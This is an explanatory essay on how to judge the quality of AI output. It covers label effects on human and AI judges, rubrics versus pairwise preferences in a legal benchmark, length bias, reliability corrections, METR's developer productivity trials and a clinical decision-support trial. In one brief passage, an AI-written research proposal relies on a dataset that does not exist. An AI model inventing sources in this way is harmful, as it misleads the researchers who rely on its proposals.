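A label effect is an error when the output itself settles the question but the reader still lets the label change her answer. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. Wright's version contains none, while GPT-4's contains nine, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 processes tokens instead of letters. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29 per cent of the time under its true label and 64 per cent of the time when they believed a human had written it. One of them praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose it 39 per cent of the time under its true label and 18 per cent when they thought a human had written it, but only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, so that drop could be chance.

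When readers can't check something, they can reasonably use its label as evidence, as long as they adjust by about as much as the sources' records justify. With the two sources that are right 95 and 50 per cent of the time, someone who has run only the weak check should be about 22 points more confident in the better source, but the same gap would be an error after the strict check. A participant who has never heard of alexandrines might sensibly defer to the author who devised the exercise, so Haverals and Martin's 13.7 points may not all be bias.

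Most of these experiments can't show how large the adjustment should be. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* objects that researchers usually keep the true source constant, often by using only human-made items, and so can't measure whether the sources differ. Raj told PsyPost something similar about his own experiments, which used the same text under every label and so didn't show how good AI writing is. The paper on faces also argues that a label gives an item's category but no evidence about the item itself. If items in that category are better or worse on average than others, the label is some evidence of quality, but researchers have to measure that difference before anyone can say whether a reader adjusts too much or too little.

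Labelling an image as AI-made can support one judgment about it and distort another. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 images randomly labelled as made by humans or by AI. The AI label lowered ratings most for how expensive the images seemed, which is a sensible inference if a machine can produce pictures cheaply. But it also lowered ratings of how bright and colourful the images were, which participants could see for themselves. The average difference was only 0.18 points, which is not especially big. The paper reports a standardized effect of 0.51, but it calculates this from differences within each person's ratings, so the figure reflects how consistent the effect was as well as its size.

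A reader may also value an output's origin for its own sake. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), which reports an earlier series of experiments, found that disclosing AI use carried no meaningful penalty for short stories but had a negative effect on evaluations of emotional poems in the first person. If a reader of a poem about grief wants to hear from someone who has grieved, she loses something when she learns that a machine wrote it, but she would be mistaken to conclude that the rhymes are worse.

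A preference about an output's origin can't excuse a label effect that makes people worse at recognizing the truth. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of social media posts on topics such as heart health and food safety. A notice that AI had generated the content lowered the ratings of accurate posts, but often raised those of false ones. Readers can't check most medical claims themselves, so it was reasonable for them to look to the label for help, but it narrowed the gap in credibility between accurate and false posts.

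## Testing one kind of evidence against another

Haverals and Martin could tell that labels had misled judges about the lipogram because anyone can search a passage for the letter *e*. Most questions about quality have no such check. Suppose a rubric gives lease memo A more points than memo B, but the partner prefers B. If we define a good memo as one that she prefers, or as one that scores well on the rubric, the method in our definition can never be mistaken and the other must be wrong. Comparing the two then shows only that they disagree.

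According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this circularity is partly why few researchers have compared rubrics directly with preferences. The paper describes three ways around it: measuring how far raters agree, comparing verdicts with an external standard, and deliberately making some outputs better than others. Each relies on an assumption that may be false.

### Agreement between raters

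Researchers treat high agreement between raters as a point in a method's favour, because if two lawyers who use the same method keep contradicting each other, at least one of them is often wrong. But as with panels of AI judges, agreement is misleading if the raters share their errors. Suppose two lawyers each pick the better of two memos 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 58 per cent of pairs, because both are right on 49 per cent and both are wrong on 9 per cent. If both instead always pick the longer memo, and the longer memo is better 70 per cent of the time, they are just as accurate but agree on every pair.

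A rubric can also raise agreement by making the question easier. Two people who count the cases cited in a memo will nearly always get the same number, whether or not the cases are still good law. Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree closely when they use a rubric, because it narrows what they look at, and when they compare two texts, because that is easier than scoring one.

### External standards

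An external standard is a fact that neither method produced, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Researchers can show a judge one correct and one incorrect answer and count how often it picks the correct one. In mathematics education, they have compared pairwise judgments with ordinary exam marks.

The standard has to track quality, and it mustn't reward anything irrelevant that one of the methods also rewards. Real-world results may not track quality closely enough. Yang and colleagues considered asking lawyers which of two briefs had won its case, but the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the briefs are. A method that predicted the winner well might just be detecting which side had the easier case.

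A judge can score well against published labels by relying on irrelevant features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, took five public datasets that label one of two answers as better and tried to predict the labels from the surface form of the answers alone. Their predictions matched the labels about 55 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. One of the datasets, RewardBench, restricts the length of the preferred answers so that favouring long answers won't help a judge. But always picking the shorter answer matches the label on 59.7 per cent of the pairs, so a judge that favours short answers would look better than it is.

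### The JudgmentBench experiment

Researchers can avoid relying on ratings or existing labels by creating the difference in quality themselves. For example, a property lawyer could take a sound memo, replace a valid case with an overruled one, and check whether the original scores higher on the rubric and whether the partner prefers it. She knows the original is better because she introduced the error. This assumes that the change affects quality and nothing else a judge might respond to. A single planted error meets both conditions fairly well, but an instruction to write a worse memo may also change its length, layout or tone.

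Yang and colleagues used instructions of this kind to compare rubrics with pairwise preferences. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Sixteen tasks concerned transactions, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and fourteen concerned litigation, such as drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task that awards points for substance, structure and style and deducts them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

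Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each document at each of three levels. The prompts differed only in whether they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level. Lawyers alternated between scoring all three outputs against the rubric and picking the better output in each of the three possible pairs, and never used both methods on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

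| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order (win rate) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 91% | 57% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences recovered the intended order better than rubrics did and took less than half the time. The difference in win rate is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent interval: 6.7 to 18.6 points). Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, and all did better with preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap, scoring 89.0 per cent with preferences and 46.5 per cent with rubrics.

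### Why the correlations differ more than the win rates

The gap between rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 looks far larger than the gap between win rates of 66.9 and 54.2 per cent, partly because the scales differ. Guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a win rate of 50 per cent. The win rates become 0.34 and 0.08 when converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

Most of the remaining difference comes from pooling the judgments. The win rate counts each lawyer's comparisons separately. To get the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the judgments on a task, using a Bradley–Terry model for preferences and an average for rubric scores. They then checked whether the three levels were ranked in the intended order.

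Pooling judgments can greatly strengthen a modest tendency. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67 per cent chance of picking the higher level, the majority will pick it about 93 per cent of the time, close to the 91 per cent reached by the pooled preferences. If each judge is right only 54 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 64 per cent, and the pooled rubric scores reached 57. The rank correlation is also sensitive to small changes, because there are only three levels and swapping two neighbouring ones cuts a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

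The relevant figure depends on the method's use. A company that pools thousands of preferences to rank its models can expect something like the higher figure, while a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos should expect something closer to 67 per cent. Pooling can't remove an error that the preferences share, such as one caused by a rubric that favours the wrong order.

The rubrics seem to have had this kind of problem. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate outputs criterion by criterion, 75.4 per cent of the comparisons were ties. The excellent output earned more points in 14.1 per cent and fewer in 10.5 per cent. Ties may have been common because the same model wrote every version from the same material, and so included most of the same points each time. The rubrics did cover relevant qualities, since a check of 84 criteria from five rubrics found that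 80 per cent concerned one of the six qualities, usually completeness.

### The longer output

The result is less convincing because the outputs also differed in length. The output at the higher level was longer in 99.3 per cent of the lawyers' comparisons, and the excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. A program that always picked the longer output would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly and done better than all 51 lawyers combined. The lawyers picked the longer output only about two-thirds of the time, so they weren't following that rule, but length may still have influenced them.

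Agreement between the lawyers can't show whether they chose outputs for quality or for length. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3 per cent of the time. Two people who each independently picked the higher level 67 per cent of the time would agree about 56 per cent of the time, and so would two people who each independently picked the longer output 67 per cent of the time, whatever its quality.

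Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent output and had the model rewrite the lower one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent output won 43.7 per cent of them, down from 70.3 per cent of the same comparisons before the change.

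To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that

win rate before = 50 + *Q* + *L*

win rate after = 50 + *Q* − *L*

where *L* is the effect of being longer and *Q* is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. The two win rates give *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. The excellent outputs' original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66 per cent of it was associated with length. With only twelve lawyers the estimate is rough, and the interval runs from about 44 to 94 per cent.

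The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the other output changes only its length. The second assumption is doubtful. A model that has to fill 3,000 words may add useful analysis, so some of the 66 per cent may reflect better content. If it adds padding that makes the document worse, the effect of length alone would be larger than the estimate. Reversing the length is still a stronger test than Arena's statistical adjustment, because the researchers changed the length themselves.

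The model predicts that, if the lengths were balanced, the excellent output would win 57.0 per cent of the time, which is not far above the rubrics' 54.2 per cent. This suggests that much of the advantage of preferences in this experiment depended on how the outputs were made. The comparison isn't conclusive, because all 300 pairs included an excellent output and the lawyers didn't score the rewritten documents with rubrics.

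### Whether the intended order was right

The experiment also assumes that the intended order of quality is the true one. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and judged that the prompts realistically imitated differences between junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 then preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good ones to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Neither check shows that a particular "excellent" memo was better than its "good" counterpart. GPT-5.4's check was also a pairwise comparison, so the support for the intended order came partly from one of the two methods that the order was meant to test.

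The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level 74.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for those with at least twenty years. If the intended order were the true order of quality, one would expect the most experienced lawyers to choose the higher level at least as often as their juniors. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length or been less patient with the task. The groups are also small, so some of the difference could be chance.

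The other result concerns GPT-5.4's rubric scores. The average number of points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate outputs to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones, but the points it deducted also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were almost level at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent outputs beat intermediate ones from 37 to 83 per cent. If GPT-5.4 deducted points for harmless passages, the rubric totals were wrong. But if longer documents really did contain more errors, the excellent outputs did not deserve higher totals, and the intended order was wrong. Someone would have to check the deductions against the documents to find out which explanation is correct.

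*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that lawyers' preferences follow the differences these prompts produced more closely than these rubrics do, but weaker evidence that preferences follow legal quality more closely than the rubrics do.

### Rubrics as a diagnostic tool

Yang and colleagues don't recommend abandoning rubrics. Preferences reduce to a ranking, from which a firm can learn that model A's memos beat model B's but not why. A rubric might show that B's memos leave out the landlord's best argument in half the cases. The firm could then change its instructions and check whether scores on that criterion improve, even if the rubric's total score is a poor guide to which memo is better overall.

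The two methods can also work together. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lawyer choosing between two memos might first use a rubric as a guide to what to look for, instead of adding up points. Other researchers have started with the preferences and derived a rubric that explains them. Such a rubric will also reproduce any bias in the preferences, but if one of its criteria rewards sheer length, people can see that criterion and delete it.

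### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

*JudgmentBench* compared preferences with rubrics for judging overall quality. Its prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so it couldn't show whether lawyers can judge one quality separately from another. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues mixed the levels of these qualities, so that an output might be meant to have excellent precision but intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 again did better with preferences than with rubrics, by 58 per cent to 45 per cent, but this too was a test of overall quality.

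Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety and depression. Two questionnaires may give similar results because the traits occur together, or because people who tick high numbers on one form also tick them on the other. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. A measure should correlate well with measures of the same trait that use a different method (convergent validity), and less well with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

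The table below applies this to AI-written memos, using invented figures. Lawyers score each memo's accuracy and style with a rubric, and clients rate both from 1 to 10. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely the scores would match if the same measurement were repeated.

| | Rubric: accuracy | Rubric: style | Rating: accuracy | Rating: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: accuracy | (0.80) | | | |
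| Rubric: style | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Rating: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Rating: style | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to test ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, as they are here. The correlations between two methods of measuring the same quality (0.35 for accuracy and 0.50 for style) should be higher than those between different qualities measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.25), and they are.

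They should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method. The rubric passes, though only just for accuracy, because its accuracy and style scores correlate at 0.30, slightly below the 0.35 correlation between its accuracy scores and clients' accuracy ratings. The clients' ratings fail, because their accuracy ratings correlate at 0.60 with their own style ratings. This suggests that their accuracy ratings mostly express how much they liked the memo, although the 0.35 alone might suggest that they can judge accuracy to some extent. The PRISM reanalysis found something similar in real data, where people's ratings of how factual a response was were more closely related to its length than to its numbers and names.

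The matrix can't prove that the clients are wrong. If the rubric counted citations without checking them, it would measure accuracy poorly, and a client who knew the law might be right to disagree with it. The methods also need to be really different, so an AI judge trained on the clients' ratings wouldn't count as a second method. Even rubric scores and ratings can overlap if the same person gives both, because a lawyer who likes a memo overall may score it higher on every criterion.

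### How unreliable measures weaken correlations

A low correlation between two methods doesn't always mean that they measure different things. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose lawyers' and clients' underlying views of accuracy correlate at 0.9, and the clients' ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the lawyers' scores 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Even if the underlying views were identical, the observed correlation would be only 0.63. An analyst who expected two good measures to correlate at close to 1 would wrongly conclude that lawyers and clients have different ideas of accuracy.

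Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for their unreliability. In the invented matrix, this raises the correlation between the two measures of accuracy from 0.35 to 0.47. But it also raises the correlation between clients' ratings of accuracy and their ratings of style from 0.60 to 0.80, so unreliability doesn't explain why the ratings failed.

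The correction is only as good as the reliabilities that go into it, and these depend on the outputs as well as on the raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If a lawyer's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and she scores memos whose quality has a standard deviation of 2, her reliability is 0.8. If she is just as careful but scores memos from one good model, and the quality of those memos has a standard deviation of 1, her reliability falls to 0.5. An analyst who used 0.8 for both measures in the earlier example would correct 0.57 to only 0.71, when the true figure is 0.9.

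Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large this effect can be with an AI judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on every item was certain. The judge got 4.72 per cent of the verdicts wrong on the 180 answers for which its replies were usable. A common formula for reliability, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, gave 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts, so the judge's errors do not explain the low figure.

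In simulations, Zhu raised the reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied in quality, without changing the error rate. A published reliability for an AI judge may therefore be useless for correcting a correlation measured on a different set of outputs.

The correction also assumes that the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both lawyers and clients give extra credit for length, that shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction exaggerates it further. The corrected correlation describes ratings free of random error, so a firm that has to rely on one client's rating of one memo still gets the weaker observed correlation.

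### Sensitivity and stability

A method can also be tested by altering outputs and checking whether the scores change, which requires no correlation. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Campbell and Fiske's idea in this way. Its system, also called AutoMetrics, builds an automatic score for a new task from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model proposes criteria that might matter, the system adds relevant measures from a collection of 48 existing ones, and a regression finds the combination that best predicts the feedback.

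On five tasks, including travel planning and product descriptions, scores from one version of AutoMetrics had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with human feedback of between 0.15 and 0.38. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the scores and the feedback put roughly 57 to 69 per cent of pairs in the same order. The remaining disagreement could come from noise in the feedback, a fault in the scores, or both.

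Ryan and colleagues therefore made two kinds of changes to outputs. A language model devised ways of making them worse and applied them. The researchers also used a fixed list of changes that should leave quality alone, such as rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms. They then calculated

sensitivity = share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original

stability = 1 − average change in score after a harmless edit

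with scores on a common scale. Both figures are necessary, because a program that gave every output the same score would have perfect stability and no sensitivity. Across three datasets, the AutoMetrics scores fell for 81.0 to 97.8 per cent of the damaged outputs, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. They were also more stable than random scores.

These figures depend on the edits. When a language model is told to damage a travel plan, it may introduce errors that another language model easily notices, while real errors can be much subtler. Edits meant to be harmless may also change the meaning. In a lease memo, replacing "may" with "shall" looks like a change of style but turns a right into a duty, so the score should change. The experiments with reversed authorship labels avoid this difficulty because the text stays the same.

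Chen and colleagues used much smaller edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* and had people confirm the edits' effects. Seven AI judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout. Others changed the claim, for example from saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin to saying that it improves performance in all of them. When the judges were set to be about equally stable, they kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that altered the claim. They were also better at noticing when a claim had been extended to more cases than when it had been made more certain.

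Ryan and colleagues counted any fall in an AutoMetrics score after an output had been made worse, while Chen and colleagues required a different verdict after a change of a few words. AutoMetrics' higher figure therefore doesn't mean that its scores are better than these judges. But the lower figure is probably the better guide to how an AI judge would treat a memo in which "the client can probably leave" had become "the client can leave".

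Tests like these provide the two rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a changed verdict is about 5.8 times as likely after a real edit as after a harmless one, so it is fairly strong evidence that something important changed. An unchanged verdict is only about 1.4 times as likely after a harmless edit as after a real one, so it offers almost no reassurance. A law firm could measure the same ratios for its checklist, its partner and its AI judge by planting errors in memos that a property lawyer had already checked. But the planted errors would have to resemble those the model really makes, which the firm can learn only from memos that later turned out to be wrong.

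## Comparing early judgments with later results

A law firm can also check its own judgment of memos against what happens after it relies on them. The partner writes down what she thinks of each memo before the firm acts on it, and someone later compares her opinion with the outcome. If she waited until the landlord's lawyers had discredited a memo, she might wrongly remember having doubted it.

The firm also has to follow up some of the memos she rejected. Take 1,000 memos by the model whose work is sound 40 per cent of the time, and suppose again that she approves 80 per cent of sound memos and 64 per cent of unsound ones. She approves 704, of which 45 per cent are sound. The firm can't tell from that figure alone whether she approves sound memos more often than unsound ones. It has to compare the figure with the share of the 296 rejected memos that are sound, which is only 27 per cent.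 It could estimate that share by having a property lawyer check a random sample of the rejected memos.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Reviewers often judge research proposals before anyone knows whether the ideas work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one proposal each, and had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 49 on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and experts in a small test could only guess which were AI-written. Finally, 79 reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

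The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. There was already reason to doubt that these scores would predict success, because reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea but only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

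In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had 43 other researchers carry out some of the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic they knew and received a random idea, without knowing whether it came from the AI system (24 cases) or a person (19 cases). They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers.

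| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their early advantage. The human ideas scored higher in the end, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. It looks significant on most measures only if the 181 reviews are wrongly treated as independent.

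Part of the fall in scores may be due to luck in the first round of reviews. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 5.38 overall before execution, while the full set of 49 in the first study averaged 4.83 when each idea counted equally, so some of the 24 may have had generous reviewers. New reviewers would probably have scored those ideas lower even if nobody had run an experiment. But if we start from the averages for the full sets, the AI ideas still fell by about 1.4 points and the human ones by only 0.7.

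The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. In the first round, many of them assumed that the experiments would succeed. One praised an AI proposal because native speakers of several languages would rate the results. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge, and a second-round reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human studies in six AI ideas, mostly to save time and money, although excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

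Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would score well after execution. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. But there were only 24 AI ideas, and the confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the early reviews may have had some modest value. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers now had data. Disagreement among reviewers weakens any correlation. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the results might differ for proposals in other fields, such as biology.

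### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Time is easier to measure than the quality of a research paper. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 246 tasks and 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

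The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, and the interval around that estimate ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Economics experts had predicted a 39 per cent reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent.

These developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that they were also working faster. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and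 looking things up, but spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work.

The 19 per cent figure is credible because tasks were assigned at random. If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for their hardest tasks, which would have taken longer anyway. Random assignment doesn't depend on difficulty, so over many tasks the two groups will be similar, though with 246 tasks they can still differ somewhat by chance. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the tasks in the AI group were also expected to take slightly longer, according to forecasts the developers made before the tasks were assigned. Adjusting for those forecasts reduced the difference to 19 per cent.

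Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had more knowledge of them than any AI tool could draw on. The tools might well have saved time for a newcomer to a small project.

### When people keep tasks out of a trial

Random assignment can balance only the tasks that people submit. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

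METR doesn't trust these figures. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

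Suppose AI saves a developer 40 per cent of her time on half of her work and nothing on the rest. That is 20 per cent overall, but if she keeps all the tasks in the first half out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* explores how large this bias could be. The reanalysis raises the estimated speedup from about 6 per cent to about 20, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, so the higher figure illustrates what selection could hide and is not a best guess.

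METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join the study.

### From code written to software used

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows code further, to releases, the packaged versions that users install. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with a 180 per cent increase in commits, the small batches of changes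 that developers save. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

The study wasn't randomized, so a developer may have adopted a new tool just when she was starting a big project. The researchers found no sign that adopters were already becoming more active than the comparison developers, and as a check they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These precautions help, but they can't rule out every such explanation.

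It would be tempting to conclude that most of the extra code was bad. But a release also needs people to review the code and decide what to publish, and AI may not have sped them up as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate that more code is a poor substitute for this human work. With their estimate, and if we give code and review equal weight, a stage of production looks like this:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

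Each quantity here starts at 1. If code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Releases could therefore lag far behind commits even if all the new code were excellent.

Use of the software is no easier to interpret. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

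### Fewer clinical errors, but no measurable gain for patients

In medicine, the early judgment can come from doctors who read a clinician's notes, and the later result from the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study covers 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

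A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75 per cent called the effect substantial. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

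The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record and not in the care. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell during the study, from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had improved their own practice, but the clinicians might also have learned what to type to avoid a warning.

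A second trial at Penda mainly measured patients' health. According to ReachMD, a site for health professionals, the researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinicians to work with the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* nevertheless reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions.

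The physicians in the first study may still have been right. In that study, the share of visits with a treatment error fell by 7.2 percentage points. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so few of these errors may cause a treatment to fail. If one in 50 does, the tool would reduce the failure rate by only 0.14 points, from 2.0 to 1.86 per cent. A trial with 9,691 patients would miss a change that small more than nine times in ten, and detecting it reliably would take about 300,000 patients. Epocrates, a medical reference service, says that detecting even modest gains in this setting would take more than 100,000.

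Under these assumptions, a result of "no significant difference" is only about 1.03 times as likely if the tool has no effect on patients as if it has the effect just described. The actual figures are slightly stronger evidence against that effect, because failures were a little more common with the tool, but the likelihood ratio is still only about 1.6. These calculations treat patients as independent, but many saw the same clinician, so the true evidence is even weaker. The result isn't evidence that the tool works either, because the data are compatible with both a fall of almost a fifth in treatment failures and a rise of more than a third.

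Measuring treatment failure within 14 days also leaves out some important outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinician who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult for the referral that led a specialist to confirm a heart defect, and says that on any other day the child would have gone home. A heart defect may cause no trouble for weeks, so a 14-day measure could easily miss the benefit of finding it. But Njeri's belief that she would have missed the defect is the same kind of judgment as the developers' belief that AI had saved them time. To test it, someone would have to count how many such cases clinicians find with and without the tool.

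### Why a result is not the final standard

A later result is often weak evidence of whether an output was good. Suppose clients who act on a sound memo get what they want 60 per cent of the time, and those who act on an unsound one 45 per cent, because the landlord's mood and finances also matter. A good result has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so it raises the probability that a memo by the firm's model was sound from 40 to 47 per cent. A pass on the checklist raises it to 67 per cent. A client's success doesn't make a memo correct if a property lawyer has already shown that it misstates the law.

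Averaging over many cases helps, but with these rates the firm would need about 170 results from sound memos and 170 from unsound ones to have a four in five chance of detecting any difference between them. The two kinds of memo would also need to go to similar clients. If the partner sends the memos she trusts to the clients with the strongest cases, those memos will have better results whatever their quality, and her judgment will seem correct.

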